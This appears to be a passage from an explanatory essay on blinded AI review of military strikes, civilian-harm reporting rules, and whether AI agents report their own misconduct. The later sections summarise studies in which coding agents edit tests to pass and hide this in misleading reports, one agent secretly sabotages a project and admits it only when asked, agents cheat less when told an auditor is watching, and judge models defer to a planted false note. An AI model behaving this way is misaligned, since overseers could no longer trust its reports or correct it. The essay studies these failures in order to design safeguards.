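A blinded copy may infer that a strike went badly because someone is asking about it. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested how strongly such a signal can affect a model that can check the facts. Their judges had tools for inspecting another agent's finished work. The researchers added a false note saying that an expert had already reviewed the work and found it incomplete or, where the judge would otherwise have failed the work, complete. Across four judges and five sets of tasks, the note overturned up to 40 per cent of correct verdicts.

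Better investigation would not have solved this, because in 67 to 75 per cent of the harmful reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge had investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. On four of the five sets, notes alleging failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes alleging success. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about one correct verdict in ten.

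A one-line warning not to trust earlier verdicts reduced harmful reversals by one judge from 18 to 5 per cent, but it also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected from 30 to 12 per cent. Neutral wording, such as "Classify this strike" instead of "Investigate this incident", may be a better defence, since Brown and colleagues found that a note which named a source but asserted nothing had about as much effect as irrelevant text of the same length.

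Even when a strike is described neutrally, the way the military chose it for review can hint at the outcome. Suppose the invented air force, whose 1,000 strikes included 195 that killed civilians, reviews all 195 and adds 195 that killed no civilians as decoys. A strike under review then has a 50 per cent chance of having killed civilians, compared with 19.5 per cent for strikes in general. A model that suspects the strikes were chosen this way has learned something about the outcome. The chance stays at 19.5 per cent only if the military reviews every strike or picks strikes at random.

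The simplest solution is to run the blinded copy on every strike as soon as the record is sealed, before anyone has assessed the damage. The outcome then cannot leak to the copy, and careless strikes that happen to hurt nobody get the same scrutiny as the rest. But if a verdict takes only a few minutes, lawyers could ask why the military did not obtain it before the attack, when a warning might still have saved lives.

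### Shared blind spots, missing information and new versions

A blinded copy shows what the same model concludes without knowing the outcome. This tests whether the model is consistent, but not whether its conclusion is reasonable. If the model habitually trusts a single informant too much, the agent will do so before the strike and its copy will do so afterwards. Their agreement is then no evidence that a reasonable commander would have trusted that informant.

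A copy can still catch errors that arose during one session. In Anthropic's investigation, the original Mythos 5 explained away evidence that the target was real while pursuing its task, and fresh copies recognised most of that evidence. But a fresh copy shares any error that the model learned in training, so the military also needs other models and experienced officers to read the same sealed file, again without the result.

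The record also contains only what the agent looked at. If the agent never opened the database that listed the target as a school, the copy won't see the entry either, and may approve a decision that one more search would have changed. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a test of forecasting agents, suggests a partial remedy. Its agents search a stored collection of articles and events through a gateway that hides every record dated after the day of the forecast. A military could let the blinded copy search its own databases as they stood at the cut-off, and check whether the copy finds the school within the time the agent had.

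This works only if the dates are right and the military has kept the old entries. It also cannot reproduce checks that nobody made, such as the low pass that the pilots offered at Kunduz. The copy can judge only whether those checks looked worth making.

The copy should be the version that took part in the strike, but a company may withdraw that version, and its replacement may have learned the result in training. *Hindcast* (2026) describes the same problem in forecasting, where the answer to a question that is safe to put to this year's models leaks into the training of next year's. A military could preserve an openly available model by storing its weights. If it relies on a company's servers, it must either have a contract that keeps the old version running or finish the blind review before the version changes.

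### A proposed test

The procedure withholds the outcome from one judge, but a military would still want to know how strongly outcomes affect the judgments of the agents it uses. The test below is a proposal for measuring this. Nobody has published results from a similar test, and the nearest precedent is Broude and Levy's experiment on people.

The test would use 200 invented strikes, since the results of real ones may be in the models' training data. Lawyers and officers would label each decision reasonable or unreasonable from a record that omits the outcome. Several people should label each record independently, since *Unreliable protection* found that even experts and officers disagree about proportionality. The main analysis should use only the records on which nearly all of them agree. The disputed records can still be used to measure the effect of outcomes, because that does not require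 a right answer.

Each record would then come in three versions, identical except for the ending. One would end with civilian deaths, one with nobody hurt and one with no result. The record should also contain a well-founded estimate of the risk, so that a single result gives the judge little reason to revise it. As in Nakayashiki's experiment on lessons from luck, the researchers would assign the outcomes themselves and register the analysis in advance.

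The model would judge each version once as its own decision and once as another agent's, which makes 200 × 3 × 2 = 1,200 judgments. The label alone may affect the judgment. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models rated sets of story ideas on a seven-point scale. They rated identical sets 0.29 to 0.57 points higher, depending on the quality rated, when the label was "your own selection" than when it was "another language model". *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that a stated label had little effect, but that models were more lenient when the action appeared as their own earlier turn in the conversation.

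The two studies used very different tasks, so a strike test should include both forms of presentation. It should also include some decisions the agent made itself. For those, the agent would first choose whether to recommend each strike, and the researchers would then draw the outcome at random.

### A worked example

Suppose the lawyers label 40 of the 200 decisions unreasonable and the other 160 reasonable. The invented results in the table show how often one model chose "possible violation".

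| Lawyers' label | Civilians killed | Nobody hurt | No outcome shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unreasonable (40)** | 36 (90%) | 24 (60%) | 28 (70%) |
| **Reasonable (160)** | 48 (30%) | 12 (7.5%) | 12 (7.5%) |
| **All (200)** | 84 (42%) | 36 (18%) | 40 (20%) |

The outcome effect is the difference between the two versions that report a result, 42 − 18 = 24 percentage points. Compared with the blind version, reports of deaths raise the rate by 42 − 20 = 22 points, and reports that nobody was hurt lower it by 20 − 18 = 2. Without the blind version, the researchers could not tell whether this model is too harsh after deaths or too lenient when nobody was hurt.

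The 2-point difference matters more than it seems to, because it comes entirely from the 40 unreasonable decisions. The model catches 70 per cent of these when it isn't told the outcome, but only 60 per cent when it is told that nobody was hurt, a difference of four decisions. Four changed verdicts could be due to chance, though. If each were equally likely to change in either direction, all four would change in the same direction one time in eight. Measuring this effect properly would take many more than 40 unreasonable decisions.

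When the model is told that people died, it catches more of the unreasonable decisions, 90 per cent, but it also wrongly judges 48 reasonable attackers to be unreasonable, instead of 12. Telling it the outcome makes it more likely to judge any attacker unreasonable, whether or not the decision was reasonable.

The researchers should report the outcome effect together with the share of unreasonable but lucky strikes that the model flags, here 60 per cent, because a model that flagged a fifth of all strikes at random would have an outcome effect of about zero but would flag only about a fifth of the unreasonable but lucky ones.

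The test should also use the reconstruction shift to measure the error in recalled probability. If the agent's logged estimates of the chance of civilian deaths average 5 per cent, and it later recalls an average of 12 per cent after deaths and 4 per cent after harmless results, the shifts are +7 and −1 percentage points.

Repeating the test with the logged estimates in view could show whether these false memories cause the harsher verdicts. If the outcome effect fell from 24 points to 6, most of it probably came from misremembering the risk. If it stayed at 24, the agent would be blaming attackers for bad luck even with the correct figure in view, and better logs would not fix that.

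Finally, the researchers should report the results separately for the agent's own decisions and for other agents' decisions. The 42 per cent after deaths might be an average of 34 per cent for its own strikes and 50 per cent for other agents' strikes. The agent would then be 16 points more lenient towards itself after deaths, and a military that tested it only on other agents' records would not detect this.

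## When a strike judged lawful must still be reported

An agent could judge its own strikes fairly and still cause its unit to break the reporting rules if it reported only the strikes it considered unlawful. The threshold for reporting a strike is much lower than the standard for condemning one, because the attacker isn't supposed to make the final decision on whether the strike was lawful.

### What a unit has to report

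The US armed forces must report possible civilian deaths whether or not anyone was at fault. *DoDI 3000.17* (2023), the Department of Defense's instruction on civilian harm, applies to every unit working for a combatant command, one of the large headquarters that run US operations. Units must pass on "information indicating that civilian casualties may have resulted" from those operations as soon as practicable. A civilian harm assessment cell then assesses whether the operation more likely than not hurt civilians. The instruction states that such a finding does not in itself indicate a violation of the law.

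Suspected violations fall under a separate rule, Directive 2311.01. VanLandingham (2022), in *Directive 2311.01 on the Law of War Program (U.S. Dept. Defense)*, traces it to the Defense Department's 1974 response to the My Lai massacre and other atrocities by US troops in Vietnam. Under the directive, an incident is reportable if a commander or other responsible official determines, on credible information, that it involves "a potential violation of the law of war". The official needs to find only that the information merits further review, not that a violation occurred. Information is credible if a reasonable military commander would think it accurate enough to warrant that review, given the reliability of its source and any other evidence for or against it.

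Article 87 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make their commanders "report to competent authorities breaches of the Conventions and of this Protocol". Read literally, this covers only actual breaches, but a commander often can't know whether there was a breach until someone has investigated. National rules therefore extend to possible offences. Under the British Armed Forces Act 2006, a commanding officer must make sure the service police know of circumstances that would indicate to a reasonable person that someone under his command has or may have committed a serious offence from a list that includes war crimes.

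An agent strikes a courtyard logged as empty, and rescuers find eight bodies there. Its unit has to report the deaths even if the agent is right that its decision was reasonable. If the sealed video shows people entering before the launch, the commander probably also has to report a potential violation, so that someone can find out why nobody noticed them. If the courtyard had been empty, there would be no casualties to report, but a skipped check could still make the strike a reportable incident, because the definition does not require harm.

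An investigator then decides whether the strike was lawful. The Department of Defense's instruction requires even the people who make the initial assessment to be objective and to have had no direct part in the event, which would exclude the agent. The instruction doesn't address whether a fresh copy of the same model counts as uninvolved.

### The rules in force in 2026

Both US rules remained in force in mid-2026. The Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, has entries up to June 2026 and shows no changes to Directive 2311.01 since July 2020. The department's memorandum of 9 June, *Credible Information for Public Communications Regarding Casualty and Fatality Figures* (2026), cites the directive and the instruction as current.

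That memorandum has its own definition of credible information, and it forbids officials to publicly cite as authoritative any death toll from a US-designated terrorist organisation or a government controlled by one. The memorandum covers only public communications. Assessment cells still have to consider local and other outside sources and weigh their reliability. An agent that applied the rule to internal reports might wrongly discard a hospital's figures because such a group runs the town.

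An out-of-date definition can do similar damage. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that US Africa Command was using an old definition of a reportable incident, so it might not have known of every allegation. An agent with the old definition in its instructions would repeat the mistake after every strike.

The larger problem is that the department has been losing the staff and tools it needs to follow these rules. The Department of War Inspector General (2026) found that after officials proposed major changes in February 2025, the department stopped funding a shared data platform for civilian-harm work and lost or reassigned many of the staff. It warned that the department might not be complying with its own instruction, a policy that federal law requires. The department's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence was down to nine people by the end of the 2025 fiscal year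 (Department of War, 2026). *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reported in August that the backlash might lead to a partial restoration of the program.

### What each mistake costs

The invented air force made 1,000 strikes, of which 195 killed civilians and 100 followed unreasonable decisions. In this example, its agent judges every strike without knowing the outcome. It flags 70 per cent of the unreasonable decisions and 7.5 per cent of the reasonable ones, the blind rates from the previous worked example. The table compares three rules for deciding which strikes to report.

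| Strikes reported | Number of reports | Unreasonable decisions included (of 100) | Deadly strikes left out (of 195) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that killed civilians | 195 | 60 | 0 |
| Those the agent flags | about 138 | 70 | about 143 |
| Both | about 280 | 88 | 0 |

An agent that treated every death as a violation would accuse 135 attackers who had decided reasonably, and would miss 40 careless ones whose strikes happened to kill no one. The false accusations would harm the accused commanders, and also the victims of real violations, whose cases would wait in the same queue. The missed cases would endanger people living near the next target, because nobody would have corrected the careless habit.

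An agent that reported only the strikes it flagged would leave out about 143 deadly ones. In 18 of these, the decision was unreasonable and the agent failed to recognize this. The other 125 were accidents, but the families of those killed would get no acknowledgement, and the air force would learn nothing from them. These figures assume that the agent judges fairly. An agent that excused nearly every strike as reasonable at the time would hide most of the violations and make its unit look unusually careful.

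Reporting both kinds of strike works best, but 192 of the 280 reports would concern reasonable decisions. That burden may be acceptable as long as everyone understands that a casualty report is not an accusation. The Pentagon counted 153 civilians killed in 2025, excluding deaths from strikes on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Even if each had died in a separate strike, that would mean about three reports a week. A campaign that hits 1,000 targets in a day could produce far more reports, and the right response would be to hire investigators rather than report fewer deaths.

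### Whether models report their own misconduct

These rules work only if agents pass on information that may count against them. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested whether coding agents do this. They wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. They told the agents to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but they also said that a task counted as finished only when all the tests passed. An agent could report the faulty test, or it could cheat by editing the test or writing a program that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

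Each model worked through 120 episodes. Two language models, one of them GPT-5.6 Sol itself, then classified the agents' reasoning and reports. The last two columns give the cases on which both classifiers agreed, as a share of the episodes with cheating.

| Model | Episodes with cheating | Explained the conflict clearly | Recognised the conflict but hid or misrepresented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 each | – | – |
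| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 18% | 31% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 36% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 29% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0% | 82% |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 84% | 0% |

The two Claude models reported the faulty test in 238 of their 240 episodes. The three other models in the preregistered part of the study were GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen and DeepSeek. When they cheated, they recognised the conflict in 95 per cent of episodes but explained it clearly in only 27 per cent.

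Many of the remaining reports mentioned the cheating but worded it in a way that hid it. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a temperature converter that turned 100°C into 210°F instead of 212°F, and described this in its report as a "calibration expectation". The report was accurate in a narrow sense, since all five tests did pass. An agent could mislead in the same way by reporting that a strike was "consistent with current target data" and leaving out a warning that the data was old.

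Kimi K3 cheated in 57 of 60 episodes, but in only 26 of 60 when told that a human auditor would review every change. The same notice made DeepSeek and Qwen think about detection more often, but they cheated about as much as before. When told plainly that the specification took priority over the tests, none of the seven models cheated in 280 further episodes, and they reported the conflict in 279. Small programming tasks are very different from targeting, but the result suggests that a military should explicitly require agents to report civilian deaths even when they consider the strike lawful.

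Asking a model in advance how it would behave is much less useful. GPT-5.6 Sol had rejected the dishonest shortcut in all 200 of Ozer and Nti's hypothetical dilemmas. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.04 on average) between how models described their behaviour and what they did. The models also understated their harmful behaviour.

Asking the agent specific questions afterwards can work better. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put AI agents into a simulated research project that some of the agents objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the work in 11 of 20 runs. In the case they describe most fully, it reported a successful run and admitted the interference only when a colleague asked whether its summary had left out any changes. Kimi K2.6 hid an intervention once, and ten other models never did in 200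 runs. The researchers searched for scenarios that would produce such failures, so these rates don't predict how often the failures would occur in ordinary use.

Developers can also train models to confess. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) trained a model to make occasional factual mistakes and then admit them when asked. They then gave it a hidden harmful goal alongside an ordinary task and questioned it. They scored how well the questioning detected hidden goals from 0 to 1, penalising both missed cases and false alarms. Questioning scored 0.98 with the trained model and 0 with the untrained one, which lied.

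Chaurasia, Tan and Li report that this training also causes more factual mistakes, which would be a serious drawback in an agent that estimates how many people are in a building. The training wouldn't help with an agent that sincerely but wrongly considers its strike reasonable, because that agent has no hidden goal to confess. Its unit therefore needs a report that doesn't depend on the agent's opinion.

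### What the report should contain

The surrounding software should open a report as soon as there is any sign of civilian casualties, without waiting for the agent to decide. It should also fill in as much as possible from the sealed record. A useful report would contain:

- the date, time and place of the strike, and the number of people killed and injured, with upper and lower bounds if the number is uncertain
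- the estimates the agent logged beforehand, with the exact question each one answered
- the information the agent used, and the sources and checks that were available but that it did not use, with any reason it recorded at the time
- anything the agent worked out afterwards, with the date and a label marking it as a reconstruction

For the courtyard strike, the report might state that the agent had logged a 2 per cent chance that civilians were present, had watched 40 minutes of video and had not opened the city's housing register. Rescuers later counted eight dead. Two days after the strike, the agent read the damage report and reconstructed its estimate as 6 per cent. An investigator can compare the two figures only if the report labels which one was logged before the strike and which was reconstructed afterwards. Without those labels, the investigator could mistake the 6 per cent for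 a warning the agent gave before the strike, just as Rendulic's later justification was mistaken for his reasoning in 1944.

The agent's opinion on whether the strike was lawful should go in a separate document, which investigators open after reaching their own view. Keeping it separate matters even more if a program reads the report first. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon has developed an AI assistant to speed up its civilian-harm work. Brown and colleagues' experiments suggest that such a program might defer to an earlier verdict even after finding evidence against it.

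### Using hindsight to prevent the next mistake

People trying to prevent another accident can use hindsight freely. In a review of Hayashi and Lingaas's book on the Rendulic case, Charlotte Mohr, a librarian at the International Committee of the Red Cross, agreed that hindsight has no place in the courtroom but argued that it belongs in the war room, where learning from mistakes will save lives. A judge has to decide whether the attacker should have made a particular check, while someone planning the next operation needs to know whether that check would have worked and what drawbacks it would have. The outcome helps answer both of the planner's questions.

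Judging by press accounts, connecting the system that held the analyst's warning to the main target database might have prevented the Minab strike. A ten-second query for each of 1,000 targets would take less than three hours of computing time. The connection would be worth building even if an inquiry cleared every planner.

A unit can also draw the wrong lesson from hindsight, as some of Nakayashiki's models did when they abandoned the better tool after a chance failure. Before a unit stops trusting a kind of informant because one was wrong, it should count how often such informants have been right. It needs records of lawful and harmless strikes, as well as the disasters, to do this.

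Officers may resist such changes if every improvement looks like an admission of guilt. American courts avoid this problem in civil cases by refusing to accept repairs made after an accident as proof that the owner was negligent. A military could similarly keep its recommendations out of the legal file, but not the facts behind them, because the Department of Defense's instruction requires assessors who find credible information about a potential violation to report it promptly.

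A lesson can also change how the law applies to later strikes. Once a force has told its planners that a database omits recent schools, that warning is part of the information reasonably available to them. A planner who then skips the extra query will find it much harder to argue that skipping it was reasonable.
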